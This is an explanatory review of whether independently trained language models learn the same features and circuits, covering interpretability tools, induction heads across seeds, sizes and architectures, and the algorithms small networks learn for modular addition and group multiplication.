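# Whether independently trained language models learn the same features and circuits

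## What features and circuits are, and what it means for two models to share them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers look for the concepts a trained network represents and the steps that lead from its input to its output, then test their account by interfering with those steps. Developers choose a network's design, training method and data, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A mechanism found in one language model might therefore be an accident of that model, or it might form in almost any model trained on human text. The universality hypothesis holds that the same features and circuits form in independently trained models.

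Whether models share features and circuits matters most to people outside the AI companies. Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders can see only their inputs and outputs. Anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families (a model family is one developer's line of models with a common design and training recipe). An outside auditor who wants to know how a closed model recognizes a dangerous request therefore has to study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treated whether such findings carry over as an open question. It noted that most of the field's work had gone into just three kinds of model, one of which processes images rather than text.

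### How a transformer processes text

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability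 the model assigns to it as the next token.

A transformer with no layers would compute the next-token scores directly from the current token's vector. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but no pattern that depends on words before the current one. Learning anything more requires layers, which come in pairs of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to that point a weight $A_{ij}$, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the stream the vector

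$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learns. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle where the information comes from. The two matrices settle which information moves and in what form it arrives.

MLP layers, by contrast, process each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

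Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example with one attention head and one neuron. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head L0H0 (layer 0, head 0) copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron L1N42 (layer 1, neuron 42) responds to the mixture of the two words at that position and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects the answer, whereas real cases are much more complicated.

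### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the model represents internally. The model usually represents it as a direction in its activations, the numbers its layers produce on a given input. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", one direction might represent that the text is English and another that the landmark is the Colosseum. The further the activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

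Many neurons represent more than one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore use these extra directions for features with little confusion, provided that few features are active at once. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, and found that the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

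A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The "Nobel" head and the "Prize" neuron form a circuit. So do the car detector and the features that feed it, which respond to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and to windows in the upper part. Olah and colleagues used the term fairly strictly, to mean a set of features and the weights that link them. Later usage is looser, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that much of the literature counts any collection of components that suffices for a behavior as a circuit, without claiming that it is the smallest one. This complicates comparisons because two published circuits for the same task can differ either because the models differ or only because one research team spent longer removing unneeded components.

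### The tools

The simplest way to find out whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means removing it and seeing how the output changes. Researchers either set its activations to zero or replace them with their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. But ablation doesn't show why a component matters. Removing it damages the answer to the Colosseum prompt whether it handles English, landmarks, or factual statements.

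Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching components that handle English grammar makes no difference, because both prompts are in English.

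The direction of copying affects which parts of a circuit researchers find. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, suppose the second prompt consists of random words. Copying its activations into the intact run breaks the answer at the head, the neuron and the input words, so researchers find the whole circuit. Copying intact activations into the random run restores the answer only at the neuron, because the head's output is useless without "Peace" beside it. Two teams could therefore report different circuits for identical models. In some models, when researchers ablate an important head, a previously idle head also takes over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, making the ablated head look much less important than it was.

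Neither technique gets around superposition, since a polysemantic neuron is still polysemantic after someone has patched it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to recover the underlying features. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adopts, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$, with $d$ entries, into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is typically much larger than $d$. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$:

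$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest numbers and setting the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) explains that the SAE picks $k$ of the $n$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and takes their weighted sum. With $n$ = 16,000 and $k$ = 32, for example, it would have to describe each activation vector with 32 of the 16,000 directions. Older SAEs didn't cap the number of directions. They penalized large values in $z$ instead, which had the side effect of shrinking every value towards zero.

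Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not correspond to a feature that the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. Because an SAE's latents depend partly on its training data, a difference between two models' dictionaries does not establish that the models themselves differ.

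An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. Using the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, they first trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that was easier to interpret. It had 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given input. They then traced the influence of each active feature on later ones, keeping the attention weights from the original run, and added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.

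Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence for the Texas step. But they got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers a single prompt.

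### The universality hypothesis

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks learn the same things before the transformer existed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks with the same design and data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. These weights are set by a seed, a random number that often also fixes the order of the training data. All four networks had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's responses to a large set of images, then paired it with the neuron in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated best with its own.

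Some pairs matched nearly perfectly and others poorly, and the share of poor matches varied with depth. In the first of the five convolutional layers, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and 75% in the fifth.

Comparing single neurons may understate how much the middle layers of the networks had in common. Li and colleagues then predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of a few neurons in another. Good predictions took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In these layers, small groups of neurons represented the same information in both networks but divided it differently among themselves. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

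Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned the idea into a research program five years later. *Zoom In* makes three claims, which it describes as speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect them into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". As evidence for the last claim, they showed neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail, in four image networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They called this evidence anecdotal. They were also unpersuaded by the kind of correlations that Li and colleagues had used, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate highly and still be different features. They thought a proper demonstration would find matching features in several successive layers of many models, and then show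 that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would become a different kind of research, rather than collapse, if universality were false. If the hypothesis is true in its strongest sense, researchers can compile something like a "periodic table" of features and recognize the entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they have to pick a handful of socially important models, study each from scratch, and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons transfer.

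Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, named two positions on that range. Strong universality is the claim that models trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits, in detail. Under weak universality, models follow common principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits, as if each model made its own selection from a small family of possible solutions. The paper's experiments on very small networks favored the weak form.

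Weak universality is a vague claim unless someone specifies which mechanisms belong to the family, since any two mechanisms have something in common when described abstractly enough. Chughtai and colleagues could list the mechanisms in theirs, which makes their version specific. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the weak form more loosely, as convergence on algorithms or recurring computational patterns that different models may encode in different ways. According to the review, the strong form would be more useful, because detailed findings and the methods based on them could transfer more readily between models.

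Chughtai and colleagues suggest that if universality fails altogether, the field should put its effort into automated tools that can interpret each important model directly. This is reasonable advice for a company that holds the weights, but it doesn't help an outsider study a closed model, because every tool described above needs access to the model's activations.

### When two circuits are the same

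In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who studies Pythia-14m, a very small open model with six layers of four attention heads each, and finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 link adjectives to their nouns. Trott asks what, if anything, we could infer from this result about other models. We could not infer that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 do the same job elsewhere, because the heads in a layer have no meaningful order. A second training run from another seed could produce the same head under a different number.

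Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The residual stream can even be rotated. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect two models to represent "Texas" with the same direction.

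*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) includes this freedom in its hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, two seeds learn the same features if some rotation aligns their feature directions, even though the directions differ beforehand. This is sensible but permissive, because a rotation, combined with a reflection if needed, can map any set of perpendicular directions onto any other set of the same size. A match therefore means little unless the rotation also works on data that wasn't used to choose it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead proposes an algorithm to estimate whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is.

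*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) divides the question into five axes of correspondence along which a finding about one model might hold for another. The approach borrows from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell and researchers compare them by function, anatomy, timing and other properties. The claims below apply these axes to the imaginary adjective-noun heads.

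| Axis | What has to match | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job that the components do | Every model has heads that link adjectives to nouns, and removing them harms the same ability. |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads appear after each model has seen about 2 billion tokens. |
| Positional | Where they sit, in absolute or relative terms | The heads lie halfway up the stack of layers in every model. |
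| Relational | How they connect to other components | The heads always sit in the layer just after heads that attend to the previous token. |
| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. |

Two circuits can match on one axis but not another. For example, when Trott tried the framework on heads that attend to the previous token, their timing was much more consistent across models than their position. Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement is informative, particularly when it corresponds to a known difference between the models, such as size.

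Matching function alone is a weak requirement for a surrogate, however. Two models could link adjectives to nouns through quite different mechanisms, and someone who had mapped one would know what to look for in the other but not where to find it or how its parts fit together. Strong universality would also require agreement on the relational axis, and arguably on the configurational one. Outsiders cannot settle even the functional question for a closed model, because they can see that it handles adjectives correctly but cannot remove an attention head and test whether the ability disappears.

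## Induction heads across seeds, sizes and architectures

The induction circuit continues sequences that have already appeared in a text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the circuit raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word. It is a natural first test of universality because researchers have found it, or something very like it, in transformers of many sizes, in a language model with no attention heads, and in models trained on proteins.

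### How the circuit works

Knowledge of English is little help in predicting what follows the four tokens "blue seven fork blue", but if the sequence is repeating, the next token is "seven". Two attention heads in different layers are enough for a model to make this prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream at "seven" then encodes both "seven" and the fact that "blue" came before it. The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the final "blue", it attends to "seven", because the token before "seven" was "blue", and copies it, which raises the score for "seven".

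An attention head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position up to it. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is large when $q_i \cdot k_j$ is larger than the same product for other positions. In the example, the query at the final "blue" represents "blue". The key at "seven" also represents "blue", because the induction head's $W_K$ reads the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a model with only one attention layer can't form this circuit, because its key at "seven" can't depend on the token before it.

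Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different version in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In that version, the earlier head acts at the final "blue", where it attends to the first "blue" and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one and attends to position 2. This works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream, which GPT-2 does but the models Olsson's team trained do not. Both versions use two heads and give the same answer but route the information differently, which weak universality allows.

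### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 34 transformers using snapshots saved during training. The small models had one to six layers, and some had no MLPs. A series of full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

To find induction heads, the team gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens were random, a head could not do well just by favoring words that usually go together. During the repeat, an induction head had to attend to the token that had followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct token.

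This test measures behavior, so both versions of the circuit pass it. In small attention-only models, the researchers could also read the mechanism from the weights, and all the induction heads they examined had the expected connection to a previous-token head. They could not read the mechanism this way in models with MLP layers, which include every model of practical interest.

Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads. They appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which was perhaps 1–2% of the way through for the large models. The transition left a bump in the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) notes that researchers still knew little about why these heads appear all at once, or why a model has more than one.

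In-context learning improved in the same window. Olsson and colleagues used the term to mean that a model predicts better when it has more text to go on, and they measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The difference was less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats afterwards, which means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. The difference then barely changed for the rest of training, and it was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

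Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect, so the team also intervened. In some models they replaced each key with a blend of the current and previous keys:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single head can detect that "blue" came before "seven". One-layer models with blended keys did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The team also ablated individual heads and found that in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they had no ablations for the full-scale series.

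This is strong evidence for universality across model sizes but weak evidence across seeds, because each model was trained only once and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A second set of small models, trained only on internet books, also went through the same transition.

In comments published with the paper, outside researchers reported similar evidence from other developers' models. Tom Lieberum applied the behavioral test to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models. Scherlis also tested how well idealized attention patterns could replace the heads' real ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating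 the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to match two tokens added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

Larger models also contained heads that only partly fit the definition of an induction head. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped translate between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying, whereas a literal copying head in the same model scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying.

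### How much in-context learning the heads explain

"In-context learning" more often means performing a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, by matching text loosely rather than exactly.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads as explanations of in-context learning. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into prompts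 with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer became more probable, the head's output carried information about the task.

They ablated induction heads and function-vector heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Since some heads score well on both tests, they repeated the ablations with the top heads of the other kind left intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

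On Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The correct answers in Yin and Steinhardt's tasks also never appeared in the prompt, so literal copying could not have supplied them.

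In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Olsson and colleagues had already considered their case stronger for the moment of transition than for the end of training, because much could change inside a model while their measure stayed flat.

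Induction scores were similar at every model size, but task performance depended less on induction heads as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt count this result against strong universality. A defender could reply that the hypothesis concerns models trained in similar ways, and that a hundredfold difference in size is large. The result still limits the use of small models as surrogates for large ones, because someone who had studied only Pythia-70M could correctly predict that a larger model has induction heads and still be wrong about what they are for.

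*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) divides induction heads into two types. Token-level heads copy one token at a time, as in the "blue seven" example. Concept-level heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and copy the whole word. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Token-level heads were vital for copying nonsense, while concept-level heads were responsible for tasks such as translating words. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept-level heads may matter more widely for in-context learning. Olsson's translation head may have been an early example of a concept-level head, although it also attended to the right places in random sequences. Saying that two models both have induction heads therefore doesn't specify which type they share.

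### Thirty-six training runs

None of these experiments isolated the effect of the seed. Trott did so for the first half of the circuit, the previous-token head, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). All 36 runs used the same training data. At 16 checkpoints in each run, Trott gave the model sentences from ten English stories and measured what he calls 1-back attention, the average weight that a head places on the preceding token. For head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

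$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that attended to nothing else would score 1.

Trott tracked the highest score in each model during training. This score began to climb at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens out of 300 billion. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

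The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because only four of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000. Each trajectory is therefore mostly a flat stretch followed by a few high values, and any two curves that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The shared timing is more informative, and it agrees with the other experiments. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia at about the same step. Olsson's small models, trained by a different developer on different data, went through their transition after 1 to 3 billion tokens.

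The heads' positions were much less consistent. Even in Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions also agreed little between model sizes, although the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers. Knowing a head's position in one model would only slightly narrow the search for it in another.

Trott measured where heads attend but not what effect they have. A head can attend consistently to the previous token and contribute nothing to the prediction. Trott didn't ablate the heads or check whether an induction head reads their output. Of the five axes of correspondence, the experiment therefore supports the developmental one, counts against the positional one, and leaves the functional and relational ones untested across seeds.

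### A language model without attention

Transformers might share the induction circuit simply because they are all built from the same parts. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, tested this by comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model of a different design. Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a state, a block of numbers that it updates as it moves through the text:

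$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\cdot h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

The new state $h_i$ is a partly decayed copy of the old one plus new information. Both parts depend on $c_i$, which a local convolution computes from the current token and the three before it. A transformer can access any earlier token directly, whereas Mamba can use only the information its states still hold. The two models shared a training dataset and tokenizer.

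Wang and colleagues first compared features. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of both models, then ran the models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activations correlated with it most closely. They repeated this with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

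| What Pythia's latents were matched against | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same model | 0.806 |
| SAEs for Pythia-160M from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs for Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowered the average correlation between matched latents from a possible 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowered it by a further 0.08, and changing the architecture by only another 0.04. Most of the apparent mismatch between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from differences between SAE training runs. Over a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Single neurons matched much less well, with an average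 correlation of 0.291.

The best matches were mostly simple latents that respond to one particular token, such as a word prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. This is weak evidence of a shared way of processing language, since both models receive the same tokens. More complex latents had lower correlations. One Pythia latent for kinds of intellectual work matched only loosely with a Mamba latent for words to do with books, videos and events. But latents that share a theme can respond with different strengths to particular examples, so a low correlation does not prove that Mamba lacks the feature. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature unique to one architecture. They got similar results with models of 2.8 billion parameters, and in an earlier version of the paper they reported that the comparison also held for RWKV, another alternative to the standard transformer.

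They then looked for the induction circuit in Mamba with path patching, a form of activation patching that copies activations only along chosen routes. On sequences like "blue seven fork blue", the state in layer 17 mattered most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers had hardly any. They traced how "seven" got into the layer 17 state and found that the local convolution combines "blue" and "seven" and writes the pair into it. At the final "blue", the model uses the state to retrieve "seven".

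The pair enters the state at "fork", one position later than one might expect. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" pattern. Mamba's design doesn't require the delay, since the convolution at "seven" already covers both tokens. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in early work on another task and don't know why it forms.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Pythia and Mamba implement the same induction algorithm. This is fair if the algorithm is "store each token together with the one before it, then look it up when the earlier one recurs". However, Pythia implements it with two attention heads, while Mamba uses a convolution and a state, with an extra step of delay. Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits only qualitatively, with no numerical measure of how similar they were.

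### Repeats in proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain repeated segments, sometimes with mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers trained to fill in hidden amino acids. Both models filled gaps in exact repeats with at least 99% accuracy and in mutated repeats with about 79%.

In ESM-3, the circuit for mutated repeats consistently included 149 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. Of these, 99 attended to positions at a fixed distance, as previous-token heads do, and 43 favored particular amino acids. The remaining seven were induction heads, which attended from the gap to the matching place in the other copy and were the first heads to raise the score of the correct answer. The circuit also included components with no obvious counterpart in a language model, such as neurons that respond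 to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. ESM-3, whose training included data on protein structure, also used neurons related to structure, while ESM-C did not. The copying step therefore recurred in models trained on data other than language, but some of the components around it depended on each model's training data.

### Why this circuit is a favorable case

Trott gives two reasons to expect induction heads in many models. They operate on tokens, the units a language model works with, rather than on a concept that humans brought to the analysis, and tracking repeats directly helps predict the next token. The same operation can also extend to looser patterns, so it can remain useful for more sophisticated tasks. Lieberum found that models easily learned induction on synthetic sequences only four tokens long, and so suspected that the data matters more than the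 model. The protein results fit this view, since proteins are also full of repeats.

Induction heads may also recur because there are few alternatives to them. Olsson and colleagues saw no other real candidate for the mechanism behind in-context learning in the two-layer attention-only model they had reverse-engineered. A small transformer that benefits from copying has few ways to do it, whereas a large model may have many ways to carry out a complicated task.

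The way researchers identify induction heads also makes the circuit look more universal. They can test almost any language model with a sequence of random tokens, and a head passes if it behaves correctly, whichever route the information took through the model. This definition is broad enough to include GPT-2's version of the circuit as well as the usual one.

Trott chose previous-token heads partly because they were an easy case, reasoning that if findings carry over between models at all, they should do so here. The mechanisms that interest a safety auditor are harder cases. Recognizing a dangerous request, for example, involves a human concept and depends on how each developer trained its model to respond, and researchers can't find the components responsible by testing the model on random tokens.

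## Addition in small networks trained many times and in pretrained language models

Addition is a harder test of universality than induction because a small transformer can add two numbers in several ways but has few ways to copy a token. It is also an unusually clear test, because researchers can write down the algorithm a network has learned, train the network again from a new seed, and check whether it learns the same algorithm.

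Most of this work uses addition modulo $p$, in which counting starts again from 0 after $p-1$. Clocks work this way with $p$ = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has to choose the correct $c$ from $p$ possible answers.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. The networks saw 30% of the possible pairs. They memorized these first, and got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The team then worked out the method from the weights:

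1. The network places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi ka/p$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times that the sequence 0 to $p-1$ wraps around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. The last matrices compare the total angle with the angle of each candidate $c$.

The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

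$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which happens only at the correct answer when $p$ is prime. Take $p$ = 7, $a$ = 3 and $b$ = 6. The ordinary sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With frequencies 1 and 2 and equal weights, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
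| $k$ = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k$ = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

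Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula with those five terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nothing in the task favors frequency 14 over frequency 15, however. When $p$ is prime, relabeling the numbers turns any frequency into any other, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56. If strong universality required two networks to use the same frequencies, it would almost certainly fail here, but we would learn little from that about how networks learn. It is more interesting to compare the methods that networks build from their frequencies.

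### From numbers to shuffles

The numbers 0 to $p-1$ form a group under addition modulo $p$. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every combination can be undone. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups. One was S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Given two shuffles, the network had to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

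For groups in general, matrices take the place of rotations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each member $g$ of the group, so that the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ is the matrix $\rho(ab)$ for $a$ and $b$ combined. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c$ equals $ab$. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is twice the cosine in Nanda and colleagues' formula.

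Each group has a short, known list of basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them that solves the task. This list is the family of solutions in the paper's version of weak universality.

The team trained an MLP and a transformer on each group from four seeds, 56 networks in total, and also ran 50 seeds of the MLP on S5. They found evidence of the same general method in every network, but the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. On S5, most learned two, typically the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some networks learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the MLPs, despite having more parameters. These differences are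 the paper's evidence against strong universality.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, using 128 networks for shuffles of five objects and 100 for shuffles of six, but came to a different conclusion. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices.

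In their account, neurons sort shuffles into cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that put object 1 in place 5. A neuron receives one number that depends on the first shuffle and another that depends on the second. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined shuffle is in the coset, so if the neuron fires, the combined shuffle is not in it. With five objects and five places there are 25 such cosets, which together identify a shuffle.

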